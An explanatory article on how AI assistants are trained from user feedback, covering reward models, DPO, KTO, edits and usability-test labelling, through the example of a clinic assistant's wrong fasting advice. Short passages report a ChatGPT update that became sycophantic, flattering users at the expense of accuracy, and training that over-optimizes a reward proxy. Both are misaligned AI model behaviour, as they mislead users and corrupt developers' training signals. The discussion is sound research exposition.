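# Training AI assistants on feedback from their users, and the biases in that feedback

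## What user feedback is and how a model learns from it

User feedback on an AI assistant is any user reaction that indicates how well an answer served them. It can be a thumbs-down, a rewritten paragraph, a complaint in the next message or a remark to a researcher in the room. Companies have long collected such reactions to find faults in their products. With AI assistants, they can also train the model on them, so the accuracy of the feedback affects what the model learns. If someone praises a bad answer, the model may learn to give it again.

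### From text predictor to assistant

An assistant such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers first set by training the model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. The result, called a "base" model, makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which the base version of Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model given further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

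Developers call this further training fine-tuning. They take a model that already handles language and adjust its parameters on a smaller, carefully chosen set of examples. To do this they need labels, which are recorded judgments or target texts attached to outputs and used as the training signal. For example, a label can be the word "wrong" next to an answer, or a better answer that somebody wrote to replace it.

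Target texts are simpler to use than judgments, because the model can learn directly to produce similar text. Judgments often come as preference pairs, in which one of two outputs for the same request is marked as better. A model in training writes far more answers than people could compare, so developers first train a second model, called a reward model, on the pairs to score outputs as those people would. The assistant then answers many requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what people want, as Lambert stresses, and optimizing the assistant too strongly for it makes the assistant worse.

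*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) established this recipe for assistants at OpenAI. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written answers to about 13,000 requests, then trained a reward model on human rankings of outputs for 33,000 requests. Each person ranked four to nine outputs per request, which yields six to 36 preference pairs. The last stage used 31,000 requests with no human labels and relied on the reward model's scores. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

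Human preference is now one of several training signals. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says its reward signals consider correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things. In an April 2025 update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs ratings. Within days it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI suspected that a combination of changes, not the ratings alone, had caused the problem.

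### Paid annotators and users

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank outputs for InstructGPT, rather than relying on its users. The contractors had done well on a screening test, and OpenAI gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They judged outputs sampled from the model, mostly in response to other people's requests, so they had to infer what each person wanted. They were told to skip requests that were too unclear. Two contractors agreed on the better output about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model had learned the preferences of a particular group of people, and that these were shaped partly by the instructions, the paid job and the employer.

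Professional annotation still works much like this. Lambert describes vendors who deliver preference data in weekly batches, after agreeing with the buyer on long instructions that cover many corner cases. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) followed 47 professionals working on conversations in which a model answers from retrieved documents ("RAG"). The seven in-house annotators earned an hourly wage, while the 40 from an outside company were paid per accepted conversation. A poor conversation could be returned to them for a second attempt or earn them nothing.

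A user wrote the request, knows what it was for and is affected by the quality of the answer. People edit an assistant's draft because they need the text, whereas annotators usually have to be paid to compare two answers. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) therefore assume that users' edits are of reasonable quality. That seems fair for someone about to send an email under their own name, but less so for someone in a hurry who clicks on one of two answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) deals with such clicks by including a separate level of attentiveness for each user in its statistical model, so that developers can filter out casual choices.

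Users also have their own aims and follow no guidelines when they give feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined logs of real conversations and found people praising a model for complying with requests it should have refused. Other feedback is sincere but reflects one person's preferences. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, mention a person who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan. That correction is right for that person, but a model shouldn't learn to apply it to everyone who asks for pasta. They had a language model sort complaints and corrections from real conversations, and it judged that only 47.9% should apply to all users who ask the same question.

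Annotators are not necessarily a safer source of feedback than users. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, point out that annotators' preferences often differ a good deal from those of real users, and annotators can't check facts that only the user knows. But annotation is a controlled process, because the developer knows who the annotators are, what they read before judging, and what they judged.

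### Where user feedback arises

Users give explicit feedback on purpose, as a rating, an edit, a correction (stating or rewriting what the output should have been) or a failure report (saying that an output was wrong or harmful, with or without a better answer). Implicit feedback is inferred from their behaviour, such as rewording a request and making it again. How much of each kind a developer gets depends heavily on the setting.

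People usually use a released assistant alone, on a phone or laptop, and may never have opened the terms, settings and help pages where the company explains how it uses their data. OpenAI explains in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it may train on conversations from individual accounts unless the user opts out, and that a thumbs rating can allow it to train on the entire conversation even if they have opted out. Anthropic tells consumers in *Is my data used for model training?* that when they rate a response, it stores the whole conversation for up to five years, separates it from their user ID before use and may train on it. On a separate page of the same title for commercial products, the more likely category for a clinic's assistant, Anthropic promises not to train on conversations by default, though it may do so if someone sends a rating; organisations on some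 plans can switch the rating buttons off. The developer may therefore have a log of the conversation, the rating and perhaps a comment, but the log does not show the person's face or what they did after closing the window.

In a usability test, a person does set tasks with a system while researchers observe. A moderator sits with the participant or joins by video, and colleagues may watch too. The moderator typically explains the purpose of the session, says that it tests the software and not the participant, and asks for consent to record. The team keeps a recording of the screen and the voice, its own notes and usually a short questionnaire. The team sees far more than a log would show, but the participant has less at stake, because the tasks are often based on somebody else's problem. The team decides whether to mention that the session will also produce training data.

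In co-design, future users help decide what a system should do. For a clinic's assistant, patients might spend an afternoon with nurses, a designer and a developer. The organisers tell the patients that their views will shape the product, which is why they were invited. The record consists of notes, sketches, sample dialogues and any rules the group settled on. The session can yield a target text before the assistant has answered anyone, though it may be hard to tell afterwards how many participants really agreed with it.

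### A wrong fasting instruction

Suppose a clinic offers its patients an AI assistant for questions about appointments. A patient with a blood test at nine the next morning asks whether she can have breakfast first, and the assistant says a light breakfast is fine. This is wrong, because the test requires fasting. The patient notices the mistake because she has the clinic's letter in front of her, which tells her to have nothing but water from eleven the night before.

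Her reaction could reach the developer in several forms:

- She presses thumbs-down. The developer learns that she disliked the answer but has no reason for it, and she might equally have objected to its tone or length.
- She types, "My letter says only water after 11 pm." This is a correction. It identifies the error and supplies most of a better answer, and it holds for every patient with the same instructions, unlike the vegan pasta.
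- In a usability test, she turns to the moderator and remarks that it "might be a bit off about the breakfast". A researcher has to write this down and decide how serious a complaint it was.
- She does nothing. She trusts the letter, skips breakfast and closes the window, and the log looks just like that of a patient who got a correct answer and left content.

Some replies fall in between. She might ask, "Even for a fasting test?", or repeat her question with more detail. Don-Yehiya and colleagues sort feedback messages into five categories: repeating or rephrasing, pointing out an error with a correction, pointing out an error without one, asking for clarification, and praise. Most conversations contain no such feedback, however. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4 to search about 149,000 real multi-turn conversations for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, and found them in roughly 12.8%.

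Without the letter, she would probably have thanked the assistant and perhaps left a thumbs-up, because a person's reaction can't reflect information they don't have. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports this problem in experiments with small language models and simulated customers. In one experiment, the customers could see the conversation but not the database that showed whether the agent had done what they asked. A separate model read their reactions correctly and selected the apparently successful attempts for training. Of those attempts, 80% were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Simulated customers are a rough guide to real ones, but real customers also can't react to failures they don't know about.

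### Noise and bias

Even a patient who has noticed the error can leave a misleading label. Random errors in the labels (noise) average out as labels accumulate, but errors that point the same way (systematic bias) do not.

A hypothetical example shows how random error differs from bias. Suppose that every patient who gets the wrong fasting instruction notices, and that one in ten presses the wrong thumb by accident. With enough ratings, the share of thumbs-down settles near 90%, and the developer correctly concludes that the answer was bad. Now suppose that nobody presses the wrong thumb by accident, but six in ten press thumbs-up out of courtesy. The share of thumbs-up will typically fall within about ten percentage points of 60% with 25 ratings and within about one point with 2,500, so the extra ratings only make the developer more confident that the bad answer was good.

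Agreement between raters does not separate the two. The contractors' 73% measures how often they made the same choice, but people who share a bias can agree and all be wrong. Disagreement is not always noise either, since two people may want different things. Lambert lists whether to treat it as noise or as a signal among the open questions.

User feedback can also suffer from selection bias, which arises when the people who give feedback differ from those who do not. If only furious patients press the feedback button, the ratings will not reflect the opinions of other patients.

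Three other biases affect the answers of people who do respond. Demand characteristics are cues in a study that reveal what the researcher expects and so change participants' answers, as when a moderator introduces the assistant as "our much improved version". Social desirability bias is the tendency to answer in ways that make one look good to others, for example by being gracious about the assistant's poor response in front of the person who built it. Knowledge of training is a person's awareness that a developer will train a model on their responses, which can lead them to give the reaction they want the model to learn from instead of their real one.

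A reader can't tell from the transcript whether any of these influenced the patient's mild remark that the assistant "might be a bit off", or whether she really thought the mistake was small.

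## How ratings, corrections and edits become training labels

Before a user's remark can train a model, a person or program has to turn it into a target text, a preference pair, or a single output marked good or bad. Each form has its own loss, a formula that measures how badly the model's current behaviour fits the labels. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. The same reaction often fits more than one form, and the developer's choice affects how much of the user's meaning reaches the model.

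### Edits as target texts

Edits are the easiest feedback to convert into training labels. Suppose a nurse at a clinic checks the assistant's replies before they go out. She deletes "A light breakfast is fine" and types "Please have nothing but water from 11 pm tonight." The developer now has the patient's question, the model's draft and the nurse's version.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the model the question and trains it to produce the nurse's text. Write x for the question, y′ for the edited text, and π(y′ | x) for the probability that the model assigns to y′ when it receives x. The loss for this example is

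−log π(y′ | x)

The loss is larger when the model is less likely to write what the nurse wrote. With natural logarithms, the loss is 13.8 if that probability is one in a million and 6.9 if it is one in a thousand.

This method keeps the full text of the better answer but discards the draft. The loss therefore doesn't mark the breakfast advice as wrong or distinguish the sentence the nurse rewrote from those she left alone. If the draft also sent the patient to the wrong floor, and the nurse fixed only the fasting instruction because she was in a hurry, the model learns to write the wrong floor too.

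The patient's correction, "My letter says only water after 11 pm", describes the right answer well, but it is written from the patient's point of view. An assistant trained to reply with that sentence would start talking as if it had received the letter. A person or a language model therefore has to rewrite the correction as a reply from the assistant, and may introduce new mistakes.

### Edits as preference pairs

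The developer can instead keep the draft and record only that the nurse's version is better. This is a weaker claim, which makes it safer when the edit was hasty. If both versions give the wrong floor, the comparison does not mark that floor as correct.

Reward models usually learn from such pairs through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every answer has a score, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

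P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here x is the request, y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the other one, and r(x, y) is the score of answer y to request x. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The developer trains the reward model by minimising −log P(y⁺ beats y⁻), averaged over all the pairs, so that the scores come to predict the recorded choices.

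When the developer fine-tunes the assistant on these scores, a penalty keeps it from producing odd text that happens to score well. The penalty grows as the assistant's probabilities move away from those of the model it started as, called the reference model. A constant, β, sets the penalty's strength.

Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result about the best possible model under this scoring and penalty. That model gives each answer the probability

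π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the reference model and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for request x add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a request, so it cancels when one subtracts one score from the other. Putting the remainder into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss for one pair:

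−log σ(β s(y⁺) − β s(y⁻)), where s(y) = log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)]

The model being trained is π, and s(y) measures how much more likely it is than the reference model to give answer y. If training has made y less likely, s(y) is negative.

For the clinic, y⁺ is the nurse's text and y⁻ is the breakfast advice. Before training, both values of s are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the nurse's text and halving that of the breakfast advice lowers the loss to 0.63. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two values of s, so training could lower it by the same amount by cutting the breakfast advice to a quarter of its original probability, without making the nurse's text any more likely.

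*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable than the older method. Rafailov and colleagues reported that it did as well as existing methods or better with almost no tuning. They left open how well it works on requests unlike those in the training data, which matters to a clinic with a few hundred edits and thousands of possible questions. A reward model can at least score new answers to questions that no nurse has reviewed, while basic DPO trains only on the answers in its pairs.

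A pair also leaves out the reason for the preference. The nurse's version is correct, but it is also more formal and mentions no food. A developer who wants the model to learn about fasting rather than formality needs many pairs in which the correct version isn't also the more formal one.

### Combining the signals in an edit

The size of an edit is informative too, since the nurse presumably sends a good draft unchanged and rewrites all of a bad one. Misra and colleagues measure size by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the draft into the final text. A developer can train a second model to predict this number, then fine-tune the assistant to write drafts with a low predicted edit distance. This method ignores the wording and importance of the correction, so changing "11 pm" to "9 pm" counts for much less than writing a new greeting.

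Misra and colleagues worked out what a developer could achieve with each signal, assuming that users tend to change worse answers into better ones. More exactly, they assume that the chance of an edit divided by the chance of its reverse equals the edited answer's probability under an ideal model divided by the original's. They derive from this that edited pairs follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which isn't obvious because a person wrote one text in each pair and a model wrote the other.

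They also assume that users have at least some probability γ of turning any draft into the best possible answer. One round of editing then closes at least a fraction γ of the gap between the model's answers and the ideal ones. If γ is 0.25, up to three quarters of the gap may remain, and a model that learns to copy the edited texts may keep that gap however many edits the developer collects. DPO has no such minimum gap in their analysis, but it may need a great many edits if the pairs cover little of what a model might write. Learning from cost looks best when the cost is simple to predict.

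They tested the target-text and preference-pair methods on article summaries and emails, along with two ways of combining them. One trains a single model on the sum of the two losses. The other trains several models separately and chooses among them during use. A program tries each model, then usually picks the one whose drafts have needed the least editing, but occasionally uses models it has tried less.

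In these experiments, a language model, Qwen 3 32B, simulated the users. It edited drafts from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to suit a hidden list of tastes, such as "brief" or "second person narrative". In half of the training sets it applied the whole list, and in the other half it applied only part of the list each time, like a person who makes only some of the changes they want. At test time it always applied the whole list. The table gives the average edit distance relative to the length of the draft, so lower is better.

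| Training method | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edited text as target | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Edited text over draft (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

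For summaries, using partial edits as target text did barely better than no training, much as the theory predicts. Partial edits hurt this method far less for emails. The combinations did clearly better on summaries, but on emails DPO alone did at least as well. Misra and colleagues favour choosing among models during use because it had the smallest worst-case shortfall across the four settings. That shortfall was 0.159, compared with 0.161 for the added losses, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs.

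The evidence for using an edit in more than one way is therefore decent, but it comes from simulated users who never misremembered a fact and made almost only stylistic changes. The researchers found similar results when they used a different language model as the simulated user at test time. They did not test with real people, and they did not run the cost-based method because it was hard to implement.

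### Ratings without a pair

A thumbs-down on the breakfast advice gives the developer one question, one answer and one rating. DPO can't use this because there is no second answer to compare with the first. One option is to train a reward model as a classifier that predicts whether an answer will get a thumbs-up, and use its predictions as scores.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed a loss that works directly on single marks. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory describes people as judging an outcome by whether it is a gain or a loss from some reference point, and as feeling losses more strongly than equal gains. KTO borrows the reference point. With s(y) as in DPO, the loss for an answer that somebody marked as good is

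λ₊ · [1 − σ(β(s(y) − z₀))]

and for an answer that somebody marked as bad it is

λ₋ · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − s(y)))]

The reference point z₀ is the average of s over the answers that the model in training would give, so it measures how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting point. Sampling fresh answers to compute z₀ would be slow, so the program estimates it by pairing requests in a batch with answers to other requests. A good answer lowers the loss only if its probability has risen by more than this general drift, which discourages crude changes that shift everything at once. The parameter β controls how quickly the loss levels off, and the weights λ₊ and λ₋ set how much good and bad examples count.

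The weights are useful because users rarely give equal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. If the clinic received ten thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, Ethayarajh and colleagues would recommend giving each thumbs-up 10 to 15 times the weight of a thumbs-down. Their rule comes from benchmarks that mainly reward good outputs. They suggest giving the bad examples more weight where avoiding harm matters more, as it surely does with instructions before a medical test.

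In experiments on models from one billion to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. Switching one model from DPO to KTO raised its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 40.0 to 53.5. A seven-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still did better than its DPO counterpart after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples.

The researchers made these marks by splitting existing preference pairs, marking the winner as good and the loser as bad, rather than by collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. To check that KTO's results didn't depend on the pairing, they ran another test with only one answer per request. KTO won 63% of comparisons against reference answers, while DPO won 60%. That gap is smaller than the margin of error on either figure, but KTO had used 72% less data. The results are good evidence that a model can learn from unpaired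 marks, but they don't show that marks from real users would be as informative as marks taken from careful comparisons. KTO has stayed in use. *MR-Align* (2025), a method for making reasoning models more factual, builds on it and cites its tolerance for uneven numbers of good and bad labels.

KTO also handles conflicting labels differently from DPO. Suppose that 60% of the pairs for a question favour answer A and 40% favour B. With β at 0.1, the model that minimises the DPO loss will still give B more often than A if the reference model was more than about 58 times as likely to give B. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that, in the same situation, a KTO update with equal weights shifts the balance towards A. They also point out that a model trained with KTO barely learns from examples whose labels strongly contradict its current behaviour, because the curve σ is almost flat there. Some of these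 labels are accidental, but others are correct and hard to learn.

A thumbs-down leaves out the user's reason, and none of this recovers it. Training only makes the sentence about a light breakfast less likely and other sentences more likely, which could favor "Have a normal breakfast" just as easily as "Have only water". Training also treats a polite thumbs-up the same as a sincere one.

### Failure reports and written comments

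If a failure report doesn't include a better answer, the training loss can use it only as a label that the output was bad, even if the user's wording contains much more information. A patient who writes "It told me to eat before a fasting test" has identified the error, but not the time after which she may have only water. To train on more than the bad label, the developer needs a replacement answer, which a staff member can write or a language model can generate.

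In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) developed a method, imitation learning from language feedback, for training a model on written comments. A model produces an answer, and a person comments on what is wrong with it. A second model receives the answer and the comment and writes several new versions. A filter keeps the good ones, and the first model trains on them as target texts.

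The researchers first tried the method on short Python programming problems. Annotators explained what was wrong with failed programs, and a 6.1-billion-parameter model rewrote the programs. To check that the model was using the explanations, the researchers gave an early version of it explanations that belonged to other programs. The share of problems it could fix within ten attempts fell from 13.8% to 4.0%. After they fine-tuned the model on 44 problems, it found a correct version for 61% of the remaining 128, which gave them 78 training examples.

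Training on those 78 programs raised the original model's success rate on the first attempt from 26% to 36%. Training it on the official solutions to the same problems lowered the rate to 22%, and training on fixes that people had written raised it to 33%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the rewritten programs worked well because they resembled what the model would have written, so training had less to change. The three-point advantage over the human fixes is small for a test of 100 problems.

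Programs are easier to check than most of an assistant's work, because a computer can run each one and discard those that fail. When the same researchers turned to summaries of Reddit posts, they had to use a language model to choose the rewrite that best followed the comment. Its choices beat randomly chosen rewrites only 56% of the time, while the longest rewrite beat them 65% of the time.

The gains were correspondingly modest. With 5,000 comments, evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model trained on human summaries. Adding a separate reward model, trained on people's choices between two summaries, helped much more. When the researchers generated 64 summaries per post with the comment-trained model and used the reward model to pick the best, the figure rose to 50.8%, which means the summaries were about as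 good as the human ones. The models seem to have learned different things from the comments and the choices.

At the clinic, a model could use the patient's complaint to rewrite the original as "Don't eat before your test." This is an improvement, but it leaves out the 11 pm limit, which the model would have to look up. If it can't, it may invent a time, and a filter that checks only whether the rewrite addresses the complaint would accept the invented time.

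### Which feedback helped most at Meta

*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2023) compared several kinds of feedback on the same conversations. The Meta study used two chat models of about three billion parameters, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, which both search the internet before they reply. Over about six months, more than 700 paid crowdworkers chatted with versions of these models on tasks such as finding healthy recipes or child-friendly resorts.

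The worker marked each reply as good or bad. If it was bad, they described the problem and identified its source. They could trace it to the search query and write a better one, trace it to the use of the search results and select the relevant passage, or write a better reply. The correction then went into the conversation so one bad answer didn't derail it.

The researchers turned each kind of feedback into a different training signal. Better replies became target texts, and better queries and passages became targets for the part of the system that had failed. Written comments also became targets, so the model learned to produce complaints, with a marker to distinguish them from ordinary replies. The researchers used good and bad marks to train a separate scoring model that chose among candidate replies. They also used the marks to train DIRECTOR, a system that estimates at each word whether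 the text is heading towards a good reply and adjusts its choice of words accordingly. Crowdworkers then chatted with the resulting models, and the table shows the share of replies they rated as good.

| Feedback in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Good/bad marks, choosing among replies | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Good/bad marks, DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Written comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
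| Better replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to the part that failed | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrections to the part that failed, and marks with DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Every kind of feedback helped, but identifying which part of the system had failed helped more than supplying a better reply. For the clinic's assistant, this would mean recording that it had searched for general advice about blood tests and never opened the clinic's own instructions. Correcting that search might improve many later answers, rather than only the one that a corrected reply would fix. Better replies helped BlenderBot 2 more than simple ratings did, but helped SeeKeR less, so the comparison doesn't show which is more useful in general.

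Xu and colleagues acknowledged that the feedback came from paid workers and that asking for so much detail might put off ordinary users. They thought free-form comments or simple ratings might suit a public service better.

A follow-up, *System-Level Natural Language Feedback* (2023), used the same conversations but ignored the better replies, because people rarely write them unprompted. The researchers grouped the workers' comments by topic, derived general rules from them, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite 1,000 bad replies to follow those rules. A classifier trained on the good and bad marks filtered out poor rewrites. BlenderBot 2 was then trained on the remaining rewrites and on replies that workers had liked. A classifier judged 55.7% of its replies satisfactory, compared with 41.7% after training on the liked replies alone. The figure rose to 61.2% when GPT-3.5 was also given the worker's comment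 on each reply. The classifier that judged the replies, like the one that filtered the rewrites, was trained on the workers' marks, so some of the gain may come from replies that suit the classifier.

The rules also show how a complaint can teach a model the wrong lesson. About 4% of the comments on replies objected that the model kept opening with phrases like "I'm not sure", so the researchers told GPT-3.5 to be confident and avoid such openings. In the version trained with workers' comments, the share of replies without them rose from 73.7% to 93.5%. This is an improvement if the model knew the answers, but when an assistant doesn't know whether a test requires fasting, a clinic would much rather it said so.

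Both this follow-up and Chen and colleagues found that models trained on comments from people did better than models trained on comments from GPT-3.5 or its contemporaries, although Chen and colleagues expected the gap to narrow as models improved. Researchers have since used language models for more of the sorting and checking of feedback, and recent studies use them to decide which edits should become labels.

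### Edits that a model should not learn from

Whether the nurse's correction makes a good label depends on what was in the assistant's input. If the input included the clinic's instructions and the assistant didn't use them, the edit can teach it to do so. If only the nurse had the instructions, the assistant trains on a question about breakfast followed by an 11 pm limit that nothing in the input supports. It can fit that example only by becoming more likely to state such limits, and it may then state one to a patient whose test needs no fasting.

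Such edits are common in medicine. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studied 30,000 patient visits for which a commercial product had drafted the notes. It estimates that more than 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. The clinician may have been right, having examined the patient or spoken to a colleague, but the model did not have that information.

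They couldn't publish those notes, so they built a substitute from public hospital records of 5,821 admissions. Three small models drafted summaries of each hospital stay. GPT-5.5 then edited the drafts to match what the patient's clinician had written, first in content and then in style. Experienced nurse practitioners reviewed a sample of 25 edits and judged them all reasonable.

Training on the edited summaries made the models' output more like the clinicians' writing but less faithful to the records. For the Qwen model, an overlap score for clinical terms rose from 0.253 to 0.380, while the model's accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. A developer who checked only the resemblance to clinicians' summaries would have concluded that the training had improved the model.

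Jeong and colleagues then used GPT-5.5 to split each edit into its separate changes and undo those that the records did not support. Models trained on the remaining changes kept much of the improvement and lost little or no accuracy. Nurse practitioners also compared the models in a small blind test of ten hospital stays. In eight of them, they found the untrained model more faithful to the records than the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on filtered edits was at least as faithful as the untrained one in nine.

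Edits that reflected personal taste were harder to filter out. Some clinicians like bullet points, for example, while others write in full sentences. The researchers asked GPT-5.5 to separate such personal changes from those that would help everyone. It agreed with experts on 13 of 25 edits, about the rate expected by chance, though the experts agreed unanimously on only 16. Removing the supposedly personal changes made two of the three models more faithful to the records, but they also left out some useful detail. If the developer is adapting an assistant to one nurse, however, the assistant should learn her taste.

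Some corrections are wrong. Suppose the assistant gives the patient the right time, but she is reading last year's letter and changes it to the old one. If the developer uses her version as a target text, the model learns the old time. DPO would also push the model away from the correct answer, and training on a thumbs-down would do the same without providing a replacement. The theory in Misra and colleagues assumes that edits lean towards the ideal answer, which rules out regular mistakes of this kind. Xu and colleagues warn that some members of the public would teach a model falsehoods on purpose.

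Checking a user's correction against the model's input catches a wrong correction only if the input contains the right information. Programmers can test a correction by running the code. The clinic would have to look up the current instructions for that patient's test before accepting her correction as a label.

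## Collecting labels in usability tests and co-design sessions

In a usability test, a researcher can ask a patient why she pressed thumbs-down on the breakfast advice, whereas a developer who sees only the rating has to guess. But a session can take an hour of several people's time and yield perhaps ten usable labels, so the team needs to record as much as it can about each one.

### From a task to a label

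Suppose the clinic tests its assistant with twelve patients before releasing it. A moderator gives each participant the letter about the blood test and asks them to imagine it is the evening before the test and to use the assistant to find out what they may eat and drink. Without the letter, participants could not notice the wrong answer, and the researchers would have no agreed standard for judging it.

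The participant thinks aloud as she works, saying what she is looking for and what puzzles her. She types her question, reads the assistant's reply that a light breakfast is fine, glances at the letter and says the assistant "might be a bit off about the breakfast". The moderator lets her finish, then asks what the answer should have been, and she answers, "Nothing but water from eleven tonight."

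Afterwards a researcher codes the recording by matching each remark to the output it concerns, choosing a category from a fixed list (wrong fact, missing information, unsuitable tone and so on) and judging how serious the problem was. Ideally a second researcher codes the same recording separately, and the two discuss their differences. The remark and the correction can then become a negative rating, a preference pair or a target text.

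The researcher can also record failures that participants miss. If the next patient reads the breakfast advice and doesn't object, the team still knows from the letter that the assistant was wrong. A usage log would not show the error. The record should state that the label reflects the researcher's judgment rather than the patient's.

Recording speech is worth the effort because people write down so little. In *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues watched 20 people rate texts by language models. Every page had an optional comment field, but participants filled in only 18.3% of these fields, often after a researcher reminded them to write down what they had just said aloud. The team then redesigned the pages to ask more directly for the reasons for each rating. Five new participants wrote 177 words on average, compared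 with 52 in the first study. With so few people, the size of the gain is uncertain, but the wording of the request probably matters.

It also matters whether the researcher asks how the system failed or why. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) asked people how a model's photo captions were wrong. For a model that decided whether someone was wearing glasses, the error was obvious, so they asked people why they thought it had happened. An assistant is more like the captioning model, since its answers can go wrong in many ways. Users can usually describe the error, but their explanation of its cause is a guess. People might think the model missed a pair of glasses because the frames were clear, when the cause was that the glasses sat low on the face. A patient might suppose that the assistant had confused her with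 someone else, when it had never opened the clinic's instructions.

### What the record has to contain

The engineer who trains on the remark months later was probably not in the room. For the remark to be usable, the team has to save:

- the full prompt and output, including earlier messages, hidden instructions and any documents the assistant retrieved
- the exact version of the model and its settings
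- the participant's exact words, and whatever the moderator said just before them
- the correction, and who proposed it
- the participant's consent to the use of the material in training.

Public forms for reporting flaws in AI products often miss technical details that developers need. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems in *FLARE-AI*. Developers told them that they needed to know the model, its version, how the person had reached it (through a website, say, or another company's product) and where the person was. Most forms collected only the model's name, or left the rest to free text. Longer forms help developers but discourage people from reporting. In a session, the team can avoid this trade-off by having software save the technical details automatically.

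A correction may not show whether its reason came from the user or from a suggestion. ConstitutionMaker, a tool built at Google (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023), turns people's reactions to a chatbot into written rules. Someone who likes a reply can pick one of three reasons suggested by a language model or write their own. In a study with 14 participants, 37 of the 40 rules that began with praise came from suggested reasons. For criticism, participants wrote their own reason in 20 of 28 cases. One participant said he had disliked an answer without knowing why until he read the suggestions. He may have recognised his real reason or accepted a plausible one, and the finished rule would be the same either way.

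A researcher can have a similar influence. In the interview script from *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), the participant reviews a draft description of themselves while the interviewer edits it on a shared screen, and a language model revises sections at the participant's direction. A saved copy of the final text would not show which phrases came from the participant and which came from the interviewer or the model.

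Consent to a recorded interview doesn't automatically cover using the recording to train a model. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise teachers. One of the teaching consultants who supplied example conversations worried about "giving it all my tips and tricks". Szymanski and colleagues recommend that consent forms name each intended use, such as training, evaluation or deployment.

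For the patient with the fasting test, a coded record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Session | Participant 7, task 2, first reply |
| Prompt | "I have a blood test at 9 tomorrow. Can I have breakfast first?" |
| Other input | Standard instructions for the assistant; no clinic document retrieved |
| Output | "Yes, a light breakfast is fine." |
| Model | Test version 0.8, web interface, default settings |
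| Participant's words | "It might be a bit off about the breakfast." |
| Moderator's words before the remark | None |
| Correction | "Nothing but water from eleven tonight." |
| Who proposed it | Participant, reading from the letter, after the moderator asked what the answer should have been |
| Check | A nurse confirmed it against the clinic's instructions |
| Category | Wrong fact; the assistant did not look up the instructions |
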